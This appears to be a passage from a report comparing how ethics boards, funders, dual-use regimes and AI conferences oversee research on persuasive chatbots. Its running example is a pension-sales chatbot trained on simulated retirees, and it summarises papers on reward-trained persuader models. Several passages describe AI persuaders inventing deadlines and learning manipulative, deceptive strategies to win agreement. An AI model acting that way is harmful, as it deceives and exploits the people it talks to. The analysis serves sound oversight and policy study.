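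In that example, publishing the figure is enough to cause the stigma. In the pension case, customers lose money only if a firm decides to use the chatbot, and the chapter does not address harm that depends on someone else's decision. A board could justify considering the customers by citing the words "third parties" and noting that the policy counts benefits to society and future generations. It could also justify leaving them out, because the same chapter describes harm as a negative effect on participants' welfare and limits boards to risks attributable to the research.

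If the board decided that the customers counted, it could refuse approval, because a study needs a favourable balance of risks and benefits. Refusal would also hold up federal money, because Canadian funding agreements require ethics approval before the release of funds, according to *Ethics and integrity*, a page from Canada's industry department (ISED).

The American clause seems intended partly to stop board members from blocking research whose conclusions they dislike. Under Canada's narrower safeguard, a board that judges a study's scholarly merit should not reject it for being controversial or for offending "powerful or vocal interest groups". This would protect an unpopular study of welfare cuts while still letting the board consider harm to outsiders.

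The policy bases the depth of a review on the risk to participants, which suits manipulation research less well. A minimal-risk study normally gets a delegated review instead of going to the full board. Volunteers who chat about imaginary savings face little risk, so a trial of a highly manipulative chatbot might get a lighter review than a set of distressing interviews. However, researchers must report unexpected ethical problems during a study. If the pension team read its transcripts halfway through the trial and found the chatbot inventing deadlines, the team would have to tell the board.

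### Horizon Europe's questions about AI

Horizon Europe is the EU's main research funding programme, and its ethics review is a condition of getting a grant. Applicants first assess the ethics of their own projects. According to the University of Zurich's *Ethics Assessment in Horizon Europe* (2025), the official ethics assessment follows the scientific evaluation and covers only projects accepted for funding.

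The European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) has one section on projects that involve people and another on any project that develops, deploys or uses AI. A study with only simulated participants falls under the AI section, since both the chatbot and the simulated retirees are AI systems. Applicants must explain the ethical risks and how they will reduce them. Where relevant, they must also provide a risk assessment that covers development, deployment and the period after deployment.

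Several of the Commission's more specific questions fit manipulation research closely:

- Does the system influence human decisions, including economic, social or political ones?
- Could it have negative social effects, through its intended applications or through "plausible alternative uses"?
- Does it raise other ethical issues, such as "subliminal, covert or deceptive AI"?

The pension team would have to answer yes to the first question and probably to the second. A fund seller using the chatbot on its customers is an obvious alternative use, and the Commission lists consumer protection among its examples of social impact. The team would then have to justify the need for the technology and describe its safeguards. The answer to the third question depends on what the chatbot learns to say, which nobody will know when the team applies for the grant.

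The Commission also writes that AI systems "must not subordinate, coerce, deceive or manipulate people" and warns that projects whose systems risk doing so may be inherently problematic. The AI section does not explain how this applies to a manipulative chatbot that talks only to other models. A research team could argue that such a chatbot manipulates nobody, and that simulation may be the safest way to learn how manipulation works and how to detect it. A reviewer could reply that the Commission also asks about the period after deployment, and that a chatbot released to the public would talk to people.

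The guide calls manipulative AI projects potentially problematic, but does not list them among the activities ineligible for EU funding, such as research aimed at human reproductive cloning. The guide predates the EU AI Act, which it mentions only as a proposal.

### Horizon Europe's questions about misuse

The European Commission's *Guidance note — Potential misuse of research* (2021) asks applicants to consider what would happen if their methods or knowledge "ended up in the wrong hands", whether others could use the results for unethical purposes, and whether any risks will outlast the project.

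The note's list of the kinds of research most vulnerable to misuse does not name persuasion. The chatbot could still fit a general category for methods and knowledge that, if released, modified or enhanced, could harm people. Digital twins might also count as behavioural profiling technology, which the Commission lists because people could misuse it to discriminate against, harass or intimidate others.

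The team would address different types of misuse in different parts of the application. It would have to flag the chatbot as a security issue if criminals could adapt it for fraud, and would treat it as an ethics issue if a lawful firm could use it to sell unsuitable funds. The same chatbot could easily raise both issues.

The Commission suggests several precautions, such as appointing an independent ethics adviser, publishing only part of the results, or using dummy data. Simulated participants resemble dummy data, so a team might offer them as a safeguard. They would protect people whose records the team might otherwise have used, but not the firm's customers, who would be better protected if the chatbot stayed private.

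The review can make these precautions binding by adding them to the grant agreement as requirements, and a grantee who breaks them may have the grant reduced or terminated. The note does not state whether reviewers can reject a proposal on ethics grounds.

The process relies heavily on applicants' candor. The pension team knows more than the reviewers about how someone could misuse its chatbot, but it also has the most to lose by describing the misuse vividly. At the proposal stage, the reviewers have only a plan, so they cannot check what the chatbot does.

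### The WHO guidance on AI in health research

The World Health Organization's (WHO) guidance on ethics review, *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (July 2026), does not prescribe which studies ethics committees should review, and it notes that countries decide this differently. India's national medical research council expects an ethics committee to review studies that use health data sets or reuse medical records. WHO lists projects using social media data among those that do not require ethics approval in the United Kingdom.

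An Indian team would therefore probably need review if it built digital twins from a survey on health and ageing, like the one Garzón and colleagues used, but a British team that built simulated retirees from social media posts might not. Both rules concern where the data come from, so they mainly protect the people whose data went into a simulation, rather than the people on whom someone later uses the results.

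WHO uses a definition of synthetic data in which a purpose-built AI model, trained on real data, generates artificial data with the same overall properties. Artificial patient records clearly fit this definition, but the responses of a general-purpose language model playing an invented retiree fit it less well, because nobody built the model to reproduce a particular data set.

WHO warns that some people may use synthetic data to get around data protection law or ethics oversight. It wants researchers to use such data to strengthen privacy, "not as a means of escaping oversight". It also warns that synthetic data can contain "intersectional hallucinations", or false links between characteristics such as age, gender and race. For example, the data might show that women over 75 are especially distrustful of banks when no such pattern exists. Removing every false link would reproduce the original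 data and expose the people in it, so researchers have to accept some errors or some loss of privacy.

WHO mentions simulated people only briefly. It says AI could help by using synthetic data to emulate a diverse set of participants, but that such tools may need scrutiny from an ethics committee or another body before use. It is also concerned that synthetic data could reduce contact between researchers and the communities they want to help.

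The passage on tools meant to influence human behaviour is more important for manipulation research. WHO says that developers should test such health tools for safety and efficacy, that the tests will require human participants, and that an ethics committee should review the tests. Suppose the pension chatbot instead encouraged people to get vaccinated. A team that followed WHO's advice would have to test it on people before releasing it, so the team could not avoid review by using only simulated patients. The guidance covers only health and would not apply to a chatbot about savings.

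WHO also recognises that research can harm the wider public even when it has no participants. It concludes that a study using public, anonymised or synthetic data may need ethical oversight even if it is exempt from committee review. But it doubts that committees can provide all of this oversight. They usually review a study before it starts, but many risks of AI research appear later, and a commercial product can follow within a year. Many committees also lack technical expertise, and WHO's expert group feared that a wider mandate might overwhelm them.

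WHO would therefore share the work with funders, journals and the committees that control access to data, and perhaps with new specialised bodies. It thinks policy-makers are better placed than ethics committees to deal with long-term effects on society. Yet it also suggests that ethics committees could ask researchers for impact assessments to help the committees consider a study's "broader societal impacts". These positions are compatible if the assessment is mainly meant to make researchers think about consequences, but it is unclear who should act if the assessment predicts serious harm and the researchers still want to go ahead.

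The World Health Organization's ethics review committee covers research in which people interact with investigators or become identifiable through investigators' use of records. A study of invented patients would not meet either condition.

### The pension case under each system

The table compares the Canadian policy and the Horizon Europe appraisal with the Common Rule.

| System | What triggers review | Does later harm count? | Can the reviewers refuse? |
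|---|---|---|---|
| US Common Rule | A human subject | Boards should not consider long-range effects | Yes |
| Canada's TCPS 2 | A living participant, including someone who only contributes data | Risks to third parties count, but the scope chapter does not address a later user's decisions | Yes |
| Horizon Europe | A grant application that raises ethics issues, including any use of AI | Yes, including plausible alternative uses | They can set binding conditions, but the misuse note does not mention rejection |

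If the team tuned the chatbot on invented retirees and released it without a human trial, neither Canada nor the United States would require a board to review the project. With a Horizon Europe grant, the team would have had to describe the AI system, its possible misuse and its safeguards before starting. The reviewers could also have required the team to keep the chatbot private. If the team released it anyway, it could lose the grant, but firms that had already downloaded the chatbot would still have it.

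If the team added a trial with 50 volunteers, a Canadian board would have to approve it and could reasonably ask about the firm's customers. The board could ask the team to keep the chatbot private, and refuse approval if the team would not. This protects the customers better than the American rule does, but it also gives the team more reason to skip the trial.

Under Horizon Europe, a team cannot avoid questions about AI and misuse by leaving people out of the study. Adding volunteers only adds questions about recruitment and consent. The disadvantage is that every project using AI has to answer the same AI questions, including many projects that could hardly hurt anyone. If most applicants give routine answers, reviewers may find it harder to notice the few projects that need attention.

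A European team could also avoid the questions by finding a different funder. Whether another committee would ask them depends on the country. Germany has committees for security-relevant research. *Research ethics in Horizon Europe*, a guide from the Technical University of Denmark, notes that the Danish ethics committee system focuses mainly on health research. A privately funded Danish team could therefore develop the pension chatbot on simulated retirees, and possibly test it on volunteers, without an outside committee asking who might use it later.

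## Dual-use research rules and influence research

American biologists who work with dangerous germs have to consider how someone might misuse their results, even when the research has no human subjects. The rules grew out of concern about dual-use research, legitimate research whose results someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm. A typical example is an experiment that makes a flu virus spread more easily, so that scientists can recognise a dangerous strain in nature. A chatbot that is very good at persuading retirees also has good and bad uses, but the American rules don't apply to it because they cover only the life sciences. Germany's system covers every discipline, although its committees can only give advice.

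### The American rules from 2012 to 2025

Work on the transmissibility of H5N1 bird flu set off an intense international debate in 2011, as Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert recount in *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation* (2024). In 2012, the US government issued a policy that required federal agencies to look for dual-use research of concern among the life sciences projects they funded. A second policy, published in September 2014, required universities and other institutions to look for it too. They had a year to prepare, after which they had to certify their compliance when they sought funding (Federal Register, 2014).

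Both policies relied on the same two lists. One named 15 agents and toxins, including the Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and botulinum toxin. The other named seven effects that an experiment might have, such as making an agent more harmful, easier to spread or resistant to treatment. Under the 2014 policy, oversight had four steps:

1. The researcher told the institution's review committee about any project that used a listed agent, and assessed whether it could produce a listed effect.
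2. The committee checked this assessment. If it expected a listed effect, it decided whether someone could directly misuse the results to cause serious harm.
3. If so, the committee informed the funder and worked with the researcher on a plan to reduce the risk, for example through tighter security or more careful publication.
4. The funder approved the plan or asked for changes, and could make the plan a condition of the grant.

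The lists of agents made the first step easy, because researchers know whether they have Ebola virus in their lab. But a project with an unlisted agent did not enter the process, however dangerous it was.

Separate guidance from 2017 dealt with pathogens that might cause a pandemic. In May 2024 the government merged all these rules into one policy. According to COGR, an association of American research institutions, the policy had two categories: dual-use research of concern, and research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, the White House issued an executive order that gave its science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also suspended federal funding for research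 that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function", which means making a biological agent more dangerous.

### What applies in late 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. The replacement took more than 14 months. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the main change as a shift in focus from a limited list of pathogens to the possible consequences of the research.

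The policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The ban covers only projects that involve a biological agent and seek, achieve or seriously risk one of seven outcomes, which closely resemble the seven effects on the older list. A project must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". A footnote provides for weighing possible medical benefits against those consequences, so whether the ban covers a project may depend partly on how useful reviewers expect the project to be.

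Researchers still begin by assessing their own projects, and now must confirm the result in writing. If a project might qualify as dangerous gain-of-function research, the researcher and a committee of at least five life scientists at the institution analyse its risks and benefits before applying for funding. If an agency wants to fund the project, they prepare a fuller assessment and a plan to reduce the risk, which go to a single, government-wide independent review body. That body should make a recommendation within 90 days, and the agency then decides whether to fund the project.

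Under the 2014 policy, the plan let research of concern go ahead with precautions, but now it must ensure that no dangerous gain-of-function research takes place. Researchers must keep checking their work after it starts. If the work becomes something the ban may cover, they must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is not covered, and a researcher or institution that violates the rules can lose all federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

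Much of this review process was not yet operating in late 2026. The policy gave agencies until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to publish detailed guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that projects already flagged as potentially dangerous remain paused until both exist. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still listed the policy among future changes and advised institutions to watch for guidance. The older policies are no longer in force, but the new procedure is incomplete, so the suspension that began in 2025 continues.

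### Why influence research falls outside the American rules

A manipulative chatbot could meet the serious-consequences part of the 2026 policy's test. The policy's examples of such consequences include damage to the economy and to national security, and they can include an "information hazard". But the ban applies only to research with a biological agent (a microorganism, infectious material, a toxin or a component of one of these), so it does not cover research on a chatbot.

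Suppose a federally funded team develops messages to persuade parents not to vaccinate their children against measles. If the messages worked, more children would catch measles, and making a population more susceptible to a biological agent is one of the seven outcomes in the policy. However, the policy would not apply, because the team would not have worked with the measles virus. Ashokkumar's team, which tested GPT-4 on posts about the COVID vaccine, did not work with a virus either.

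Even if the policy covered persuasion on the same terms as biology, simulated research would probably be exempt from oversight. The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless it involves certain foreign countries, institutions or people. It applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. That threshold makes sense in biology, because a design on a computer cannot infect anyone. A persuader model has no equivalent stage, because the software tested on simulated retirees is the same software a firm would use on real ones.

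### Germany's committees for security-relevant research

The German Research Foundation (DFG), a major funder, and the Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences, issued joint recommendations in 2014 that apply to every field. The recommendations cover "security-relevant" research, which may produce knowledge, products or technologies that someone could misuse to harm human dignity, life, health, freedom, property, the environment or peaceful coexistence. Such research is "of concern" if misuse can happen directly and the damage could be significant.

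This definition does not depend on whether a study has participants or uses a biological agent. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert, who work in the office that supports the system, mention psychological research that could help someone manipulate individuals and social science that could make disinformation campaigns more efficient. Leopoldina's *Sicherheitsrelevante Forschung* (2022), a press release about an update to the recommendations, opens with questions that researchers might study, including why people become radicalised.

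The pension chatbot would fit the definition because a firm could use it to make people lose their savings. The misuse could also be direct, since the firm would only have to download the chatbot. The team and a committee could reasonably disagree about whether the damage would be significant.

The two organisations set up a national Joint Committee to put the recommendations into practice. It monitors the system and advises them. In October 2024 its members included specialists in virology, law, medical ethics and machine learning. It leaves decisions on individual cases to local committees for ethics in security-relevant research. Germany has at least 122 of these or similar bodies, which advise more than 300 institutions. Under the Joint Committee's model rules, researchers should consult their local committee before starting a project with significant security-relevant risks.

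The local committee can recommend changes or advise against the project, but the researcher remains responsible for the decision. Some pressure also comes from funders and state laws. The DFG asks applicants whose projects carry a direct risk of serious misuse to explain the balance of risks and benefits, and to attach the local committee's opinion if their university requires them to consult it. In some funding programmes, the federal research ministry has required applicants to involve their local committee if they have one. The higher education laws of four German states require that research ethics committees be involved.

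Local committees considered at least 124 security-relevant cases between 2016 and 2023, and gave an outright negative opinion in nine. The most recent survey, which covered 2022 and 2023, found at least 30 projects. Seven were in biology, six in engineering and two in computer science. Respondents did not name a field for the other 15, some of which could have been in psychology or social science. About half of the people contacted replied, so the real number of cases is probably higher.

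According to the survey, committees approved seven of the projects without conditions and eleven with conditions, and advised against two entirely. In some cases they recommended restricting what the researchers published. They also asked researchers to bring risky results from pathogen experiments back to them before publication. A similar condition would suit the pension chatbot, because a committee could review what it had learned to say before the team released it.

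Members of the Joint Committee have also tested their guiding questions in a simulated consultation about an AI study. In that study, researchers took software that checks whether potential drugs are toxic and used it to search for toxic molecules instead. Within hours it identified thousands of little-known substances that might be usable as weapons. The exercise shows that the Joint Committee considers computational work relevant, but the study concerned chemical weapons rather than influence.

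The system also depends on researchers knowing it exists. The people responsible for security-relevant research at German institutions rated their committee's visibility below 50% on average. Psychologists who don't know about the committee, or who associate it with viruses and weapons, are unlikely to consult it about a chatbot study.

### Proposals to extend dual-use rules to language models

In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2024), Alexei Grinbaum and Laurynas Adomaitis proposed applying the American framework for dual-use research of concern to language models. They argue that its criteria can be redefined for this purpose and recommend specific ways to do so. They acknowledge that the framework has had both advantages and drawbacks in biology. They also say that using it would have the political benefit of making society more aware of the effects of generative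 AI. The proposal came before the United States dropped its list of agents, so anyone who adopted it now would have to choose between the older approach and the 2026 one.

In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) treat simulated populations themselves as dual-use. They give the example of a simulated crowd at a large event, which helps planners improve an evacuation but could also help an attacker cause as much harm as possible. They also describe a government that simulates immigrants' behaviour, either to design better services for them or to find the most effective way to drive them out. Luo et al. warn that such simulations could also be used to optimise manipulation and social control across a whole society.

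They propose three preconditions for using simulations in policy:

- Policymakers should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results.
- The people whom a simulation represents should help to design, check and interpret it.
- Someone identifiable should be accountable for each important decision, and whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation.

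In the pension case, the second precondition would give retirees a say in what the team simulated and why. They might welcome a chatbot that explained fees but object to one that learned whatever made them agree. However, Luo and colleagues want to limit only how simulations inform policy decisions, not the technology itself, so the preconditions would not apply to a firm that used simulated retirees to improve its sales pitch. Luo and colleagues expect voluntary guidelines to work fairly well because few people so far build or use simulations for policy. This is less reassuring for commercial persuasion, where they note growing interest in "synthetic audiences".

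### How far the comparison with biology holds

Dual-use rules make the most sense for influence research if influence techniques resemble dangerous pathogens in the ways that matter for oversight. One difference is that a government can list pathogens by name, while manipulative messages are harder to list because the same words can be honest or manipulative depending on the facts. For example, "This offer ends on Friday" is useful information if the offer does end then, but a lie if it has no deadline.

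A list of outcomes, like the one in the 2026 policy, would be more practical. The table pairs five of the policy's outcomes with invented counterparts for influence research.

| Outcome for a biological agent | Possible counterpart for an influence technique |
|---|---|
| More harmful effects | People make costlier decisions that they cannot reverse |
| Resists treatment or evades detection | A false message survives correction, or a scam gets past a bank's checks |
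| Spreads more easily | People are more likely to pass the message on |
| Infects different hosts | A technique that works on one group also works on another |
| A population becomes more susceptible | People become easier to mislead |

Research aimed at the second or last outcome would deserve a closer look, although defenders might have good reasons to do it. But health agencies also want people to share their messages, and they need to reach different groups. A list like this would cover much ordinary advertising and public health research. Reviewers would then have to rely on the other part of the test, whether the research could seriously harm society.

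Biologists already disagree about how to apply that part. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the government's summary, calls the 2026 policy "a single, clear standard". But SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter rules fear that vague wording will make them more confusing. One of these scientists, the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, warns in 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, that the policy could prove too loose or too strict. About half of the 40 projects paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

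These judgements would be harder to make for influence research. Under the 2026 policy, research "has the potential" for an outcome if relevant experts would generally expect it with more than a trivial likelihood. Virologists can base that judgement on similar experiments, but experts assessing a persuader model trained in simulation would often have to guess.

It is also unclear which kind of research leads to harm more directly. A persuader model is often closer to being usable than a dangerous result in biology or chemistry. Someone who wanted to use the toxic molecules from the AI study would first have to make them, keep them stable and show that they worked in the body, while a firm could use the pension chatbot the day it downloaded it. But a virus can escape by accident and spread without anyone's help, while the chatbot can harm only the people someone chooses to connect it to.

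The harm from influence is usually smaller, too. In the earlier calculation, the chatbot led 125 customers to lose €5,000 each. If chatbots at 200 firms did the same, the total loss would be €125 million, which is serious, but a pandemic can kill millions of people. Influence comes closer to that scale when many small changes add up to a single outcome, as in an election or a vaccination campaign.

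Pathogens are easier to control than influence techniques. A laboratory can lock up a virus, and a government can regulate the supply of materials. From July 2027, according to Harvard Medical School, recipients of federal funds will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that follow a national screening policy. Training a persuader model requires only computers and language models, which many people already have. PROBE-RPO, a trained persuader, runs on a good laptop.

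A university could keep a trained model private, which would keep it from firms that lacked the skill or patience to train their own. Keeping the method secret would be harder, because other researchers need it to check the results. The most persuasive message would be the hardest to protect, since anyone who received it could copy it.

The American ban also works through federal funding. The 2026 policy only encourages institutions that receive no federal money to adopt similar procedures, and acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require new legislation. This gap is larger for influence research because companies like Baidu, which developed its insurance seller as a commercial product, would lose nothing if American research agencies refused to fund persuader models.

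In both virology and influence research, defenders often need the same knowledge as attackers. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert report that the German Society of Virology considers gain-of-function experiments important in almost all areas of virology, and believes they increase a pathogen's pandemic potential only in exceptional cases. In influence research, a health agency needs to know which rumours are most damaging, and a bank needs to know which lies persuade customers to send money to criminals.

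Publishing may help defenders more in influence research than in biology. A retiree who learns that salespeople invent deadlines can check whether the next deadline is real, but reading about a virus does not make anyone immune to it. This is a good reason to publish a study's findings about manipulation. It is a weaker reason to release a chatbot trained to persuade, because the retiree can benefit from the warning without it. Researchers who build systems to detect manipulation might need the chatbot, but the study team could give them access without releasing it publicly.

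### The case for and against extending the rules

The best argument for extending dual-use rules to influence research is that these rules deal with what research produces, not who takes part in it. A dual-use committee would have the same reason to examine the pension chatbot whether the team had tested it on 50 volunteers or without human participants.

These rules can also apply while the research is under way, when the team can see what the chatbot is learning. Under a rule like the American one for biologists, the pension team would have to read the transcripts during training and go back to a committee if it found the chatbot lying. Many papers already include a paragraph on possible misuse, but researchers usually write it after they have finished the work.

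Supporters can also point out that the German committees cover all fields but reject little research. They advised outright against about 7% of the cases they considered between 2016 and 2023, and many researchers probably never had to consult them. The German recommendations also recognise that not doing research can be unethical, and a committee can take that into account.

The best argument against extending dual-use rules to influence research is that nobody has found a clear boundary for them even in biology, where the research involves physical agents. The US government has changed its approach repeatedly since 2012, and projects it paused in 2025 were still on hold in late 2026. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the latest policy is meant to discourage all infectious disease research. A similar rule for persuasion research could affect much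 of psychology, marketing and public health. If academics gave up this work while companies continued it, the public would learn less about how companies influence them.

A ban would also be easy to abuse. Governments have an interest in what people believe, especially before an election. An official who could deny funding for research on "harmful influence" might apply the label to a study that helped environmental groups or opponents of vaccine mandates make their case. Rules on pathogens can have political motives too, but how contagious a virus is does not depend on which party is in power.

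These objections are stronger against an American-style funding ban than against German-style committee advice, because a mistaken ban can end a study, while mistaken advice only takes up some of the team's time. Even without an exact definition of manipulation, a committee can advise the pension team to publish its findings, warn the public about the tactics that worked and keep the chatbot private. But the team could ignore that advice and release the chatbot unless its university or funder required it to follow the advice.

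## What authors, review boards and conferences do in practice

Researchers whom no committee has asked about misuse may still have to answer questions about it when they submit a paper. NeurIPS and the ACL, two of the main organisers of AI conferences, require authors to complete an ethics checklist. The questions about review boards concern only human participants. The questions about harm to society apply to every paper, including those with only simulated participants. However, authors answer the questions about harm after doing the research, and an honest "no" is usually acceptable.

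### The NeurIPS checklist

NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, first required authors to discuss the wider effects of their research in 2020. It now requires a checklist and rejects any paper without one before reviewers read it. Authors answer each question "yes", "no" or "n/a" and can add a sentence or two of explanation.

Authors who submit to NeurIPS answer a question about whether they described the risks to participants and obtained a review board's approval, if applicable. Under the conference's code of ethics, which NeurIPS (2026) includes in its handbook, authors must follow their institution's review process if people interact directly with the researchers or with a technical system. If there is no formal process, they can use an informal one, such as a review by colleagues. A team whose chatbot talked only to other models can truthfully answer "n/a"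 to the question.

The NeurIPS code of ethics is stricter than the Common Rule about data. Researchers who create a dataset from real people's data should get those people's explicit consent or explain why they could not, even if the data were public. A team that built simulated retirees from forum posts would usually have no human subjects under the Common Rule, but if it did not get the posters' consent, it would have to explain why to NeurIPS.

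A different question covers negative effects on society, such as disinformation and fake profiles. Authors are supposed to consider three kinds of harm:

- The technology works as intended. The pension chatbot might persuade a customer to buy an unsuitable fund.
- The technology gives wrong results. The chatbot might misstate a fee by accident.
- Someone misuses the technology. A criminal might adapt the chatbot to sell a fund that does not exist.

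NeurIPS expects many papers to have no particular application, so it asks authors to point out a harmful use only if they see a direct path to one. For example, *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) had copies of one language model discuss how to divide public money. After 30 rounds, the copies' answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire had changed. It is hard to see how a salesman would use this finding. He could use the pension chatbot immediately, even though it also talks only to simulated people.

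The checklist also covers safeguards for released models that carry a high risk of misuse, such as making users agree to conditions or restricting who can have the model. NeurIPS requires that other researchers have some way to reproduce or verify the results, but it lets authors limit access, for example to registered users. The pension team could therefore share its chatbot with researchers who apply for it and withhold it from firms that sell funds.

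### The ACL checklist

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs leading conferences on language technology. Authors submit many of their papers through a shared system, ACL Rolling Review, and complete its *Responsible NLP Research checklist* when they submit.

All authors must state whether they discussed the potential risks of their work, including dual use. Only those who worked with human participants or annotators (people who label or rate data) must also state whether an ethics board approved the data collection or found it exempt. ACL Rolling Review adds that authors must still discuss the work's effects on society even if they have a board's approval. Without this reminder, the pension team might assume that approval for a trial with 50 volunteers also settled whether to release the chatbot.

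Authors are supposed to state on the form how they obtained consent from people whose data they use, but this question appears in the part about annotators and participants. A team that built digital twins from someone else's interviews might decide that it had neither and skip the question.

Authors also have to consider whether the data's original terms allow their use of it. They should not turn data they received for research into a commercial product. If the pension team based its simulated retirees on survey answers that it could use only for research, this would be a reason not to give firms the chatbot.

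The table shows which questions would apply to the pension team.

| Question | Invented retirees only | Invented retirees and 50 volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS: participant risks and board approval | Not applicable | Applies |
| NeurIPS: negative effects on society | Applies | Applies |
| NeurIPS: safeguards for a risky model | Applies if the team releases the chatbot | Applies if the team releases the chatbot |
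| ACL: potential risks, including dual use | Applies | Applies |
| ACL: ethics board approval | Not applicable | Applies |

Unlike an American review board, both organisers therefore expect the team to consider the firm's customers, whether or not the study had volunteers.

### What reviewers can do about a bad answer

NeurIPS reviewers treat the checklist as one factor in their assessment, and a "no" or "n/a" is generally not a reason to reject a paper. NeurIPS also tells reviewers to reward authors who are open about possible harm. This makes sense, because authors who expected to be punished for mentioning misuse would leave it out. But it also means the pension team could admit it has no safeguards, explain why, and still have its paper accepted.

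At NeurIPS, a reviewer who thinks a paper violates the code of ethics can flag it. Ethics reviewers then comment on the paper, and the authors can reply. The *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024) listed deception among the risks to look for. Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but the programme chairs can in extreme cases, however good the science is. In 2020, 13 papers went to ethics reviewers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes, such as rewriting the discussion of broader impacts or removing a dataset.

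The ACL also accepts a "no" if the authors justify it. It may reject a paper without review if the authors repeatedly leave out required explanations, or if they fill in the form misleadingly. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), the completed forms appear alongside accepted papers starting with EMNLP 2025, one of the ACL's main conferences. Readers can therefore compare the answers with the paper, which might discourage careless answers.

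Under ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing*, ethics reviewers may raise the potential applications of research as an issue. They should judge these applications by the ACL's own code, not by national rules, so a Canadian reviewer could not hold a paper to Canada's policy. However, under the *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, a dataset on a sensitive topic with possible dual uses, such as misinformation, does not automatically need a full ethics review.

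ACL advises conference organisers that ethics chairs should review how researchers did the work, and not "future uses beyond what authors discuss". This resembles the American instruction to set aside long-range effects. ACL's advice could favour evasive authors, because a team that described in detail how its chatbot could be misused would give the chairs more to examine than a team that barely mentioned misuse. A reviewer could still object that the second team had not properly answered the question about risks.

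The timing of review limits both systems. NeurIPS allows authors to post a paper publicly before or during review, and nothing stops them from posting the model too. A fund seller could download the pension chatbot months before an ethics reviewer suggested restricting it. Rejecting the paper would then deny the team a publication, but the seller would still have the chatbot. A German committee that advised the team before the project started could have prevented the release if the team had followed its advice.

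Conferences have some advantages over review boards. Their reviewers are more likely to understand how a persuader model works, and authors face the same questions whatever their country or funder. But a company that does not want to publish can avoid conference review.

### How four papers deal with misuse

Four papers from 2025 and 2026, chosen for their different approaches to misuse, show how authors deal with these issues but not how common each approach is. Moore and colleagues compared simulated targets of persuasion with real people, and Liu and colleagues trained the persuader PROBE-RPO. *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily simulated Reddit users change their opinions. *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2025) compared persuasive arguments by people and by language models.

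| Paper | Who the study involved | Board review | Misuse the authors mention | Safeguard | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | Simulated targets and volunteers | Approval for the study with volunteers | More effective manipulation | Advice to anyone who uses the work to optimise persuasion | Code, data and simulated target |
| Liu and colleagues | Simulated targets only | None mentioned | Misinformation and grooming of children | Ethical limits left to future work | Trained model described as released |
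| Zhang and colleagues | Simulations of real Reddit users | Not in the ethics statement | Persuasive messages and fake public opinion | No release of other components built for persuasion | Code |
| Dönmez and Falenska | Real posts, with paid workers as judges | Not in the ethics statement | Harmful persuasion of particular groups | Advice against misuse | Code and data |

All four teams mention misuse, which suggests that authors can recognise the problem without a review board. But in their ethics statements, the teams report only one review, which protected Moore and colleagues' volunteers.

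Other authors treat the absence of human participants as settling almost all of the ethical questions. The ethics statement in *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship*, the paper on simulated customers, does not mention the real customers on whom a company might use the results.

#### Approval for the human part

Moore and colleagues' volunteers received the usual protections. They gave informed consent, could stop at any time, and knew that they might see contentious content. After the experiment, the researchers told them that they had been talking to a language model.

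These protections did not extend to the simulated target, which Moore and colleagues released under the MIT licence. This licence lets anyone use, change or sell software as long as they keep the copyright notice. They recommend that anyone using their work to optimise persuasion limit the persuader's strategies, have people oversee it, and test it for deception and exploitation. The licence does not require any of this, so a firm could ignore the advice and train a sales chatbot against the simulated target.

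There is a good argument for releasing it anyway. Moore and colleagues' main finding is that ordinary simulated targets misjudge persuaders, and other researchers need the alternative target to test that finding. The simulated target is also less dangerous than a trained persuader, because a firm would still have to build a persuader to train against it. A more restrictive licence might have kept most of these benefits while ruling out some commercial uses, but it would be hard to enforce.

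#### Ethical limits left for later

Liu and colleagues discuss ethics in their list of limitations. They warn that persuader models can adopt unethical strategies, that people could use such models to spread misinformation, and that online groomers exploit children by building trust. Their test environment includes measures for detecting manipulation, but they leave ethical limits on PROBE-RPO itself to future work.

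They suggest two such limits: a separate model that checks each message against a policy on manipulation, and the penalty for pressure mentioned earlier. The reward formula already allows for this penalty, but it is unclear whether it would be large enough to have an effect.

During training, the persuader earns 3 points for full agreement and loses 1 if the conversation ends without a decision. It also earns a smaller reward for making the target more receptive. The program scores the target's answer to each question from −1 (certainly no) to +1 (certainly yes), and this reward is a quarter of the average change in those scores.

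Suppose the researchers added a question about pressure to the existing three, and a target went from certain that it felt no pressure to certain that it did. The answer would change by 2, so the penalty would be

0.5 × (2 ÷ 2) ÷ 4 = 0.125 points.

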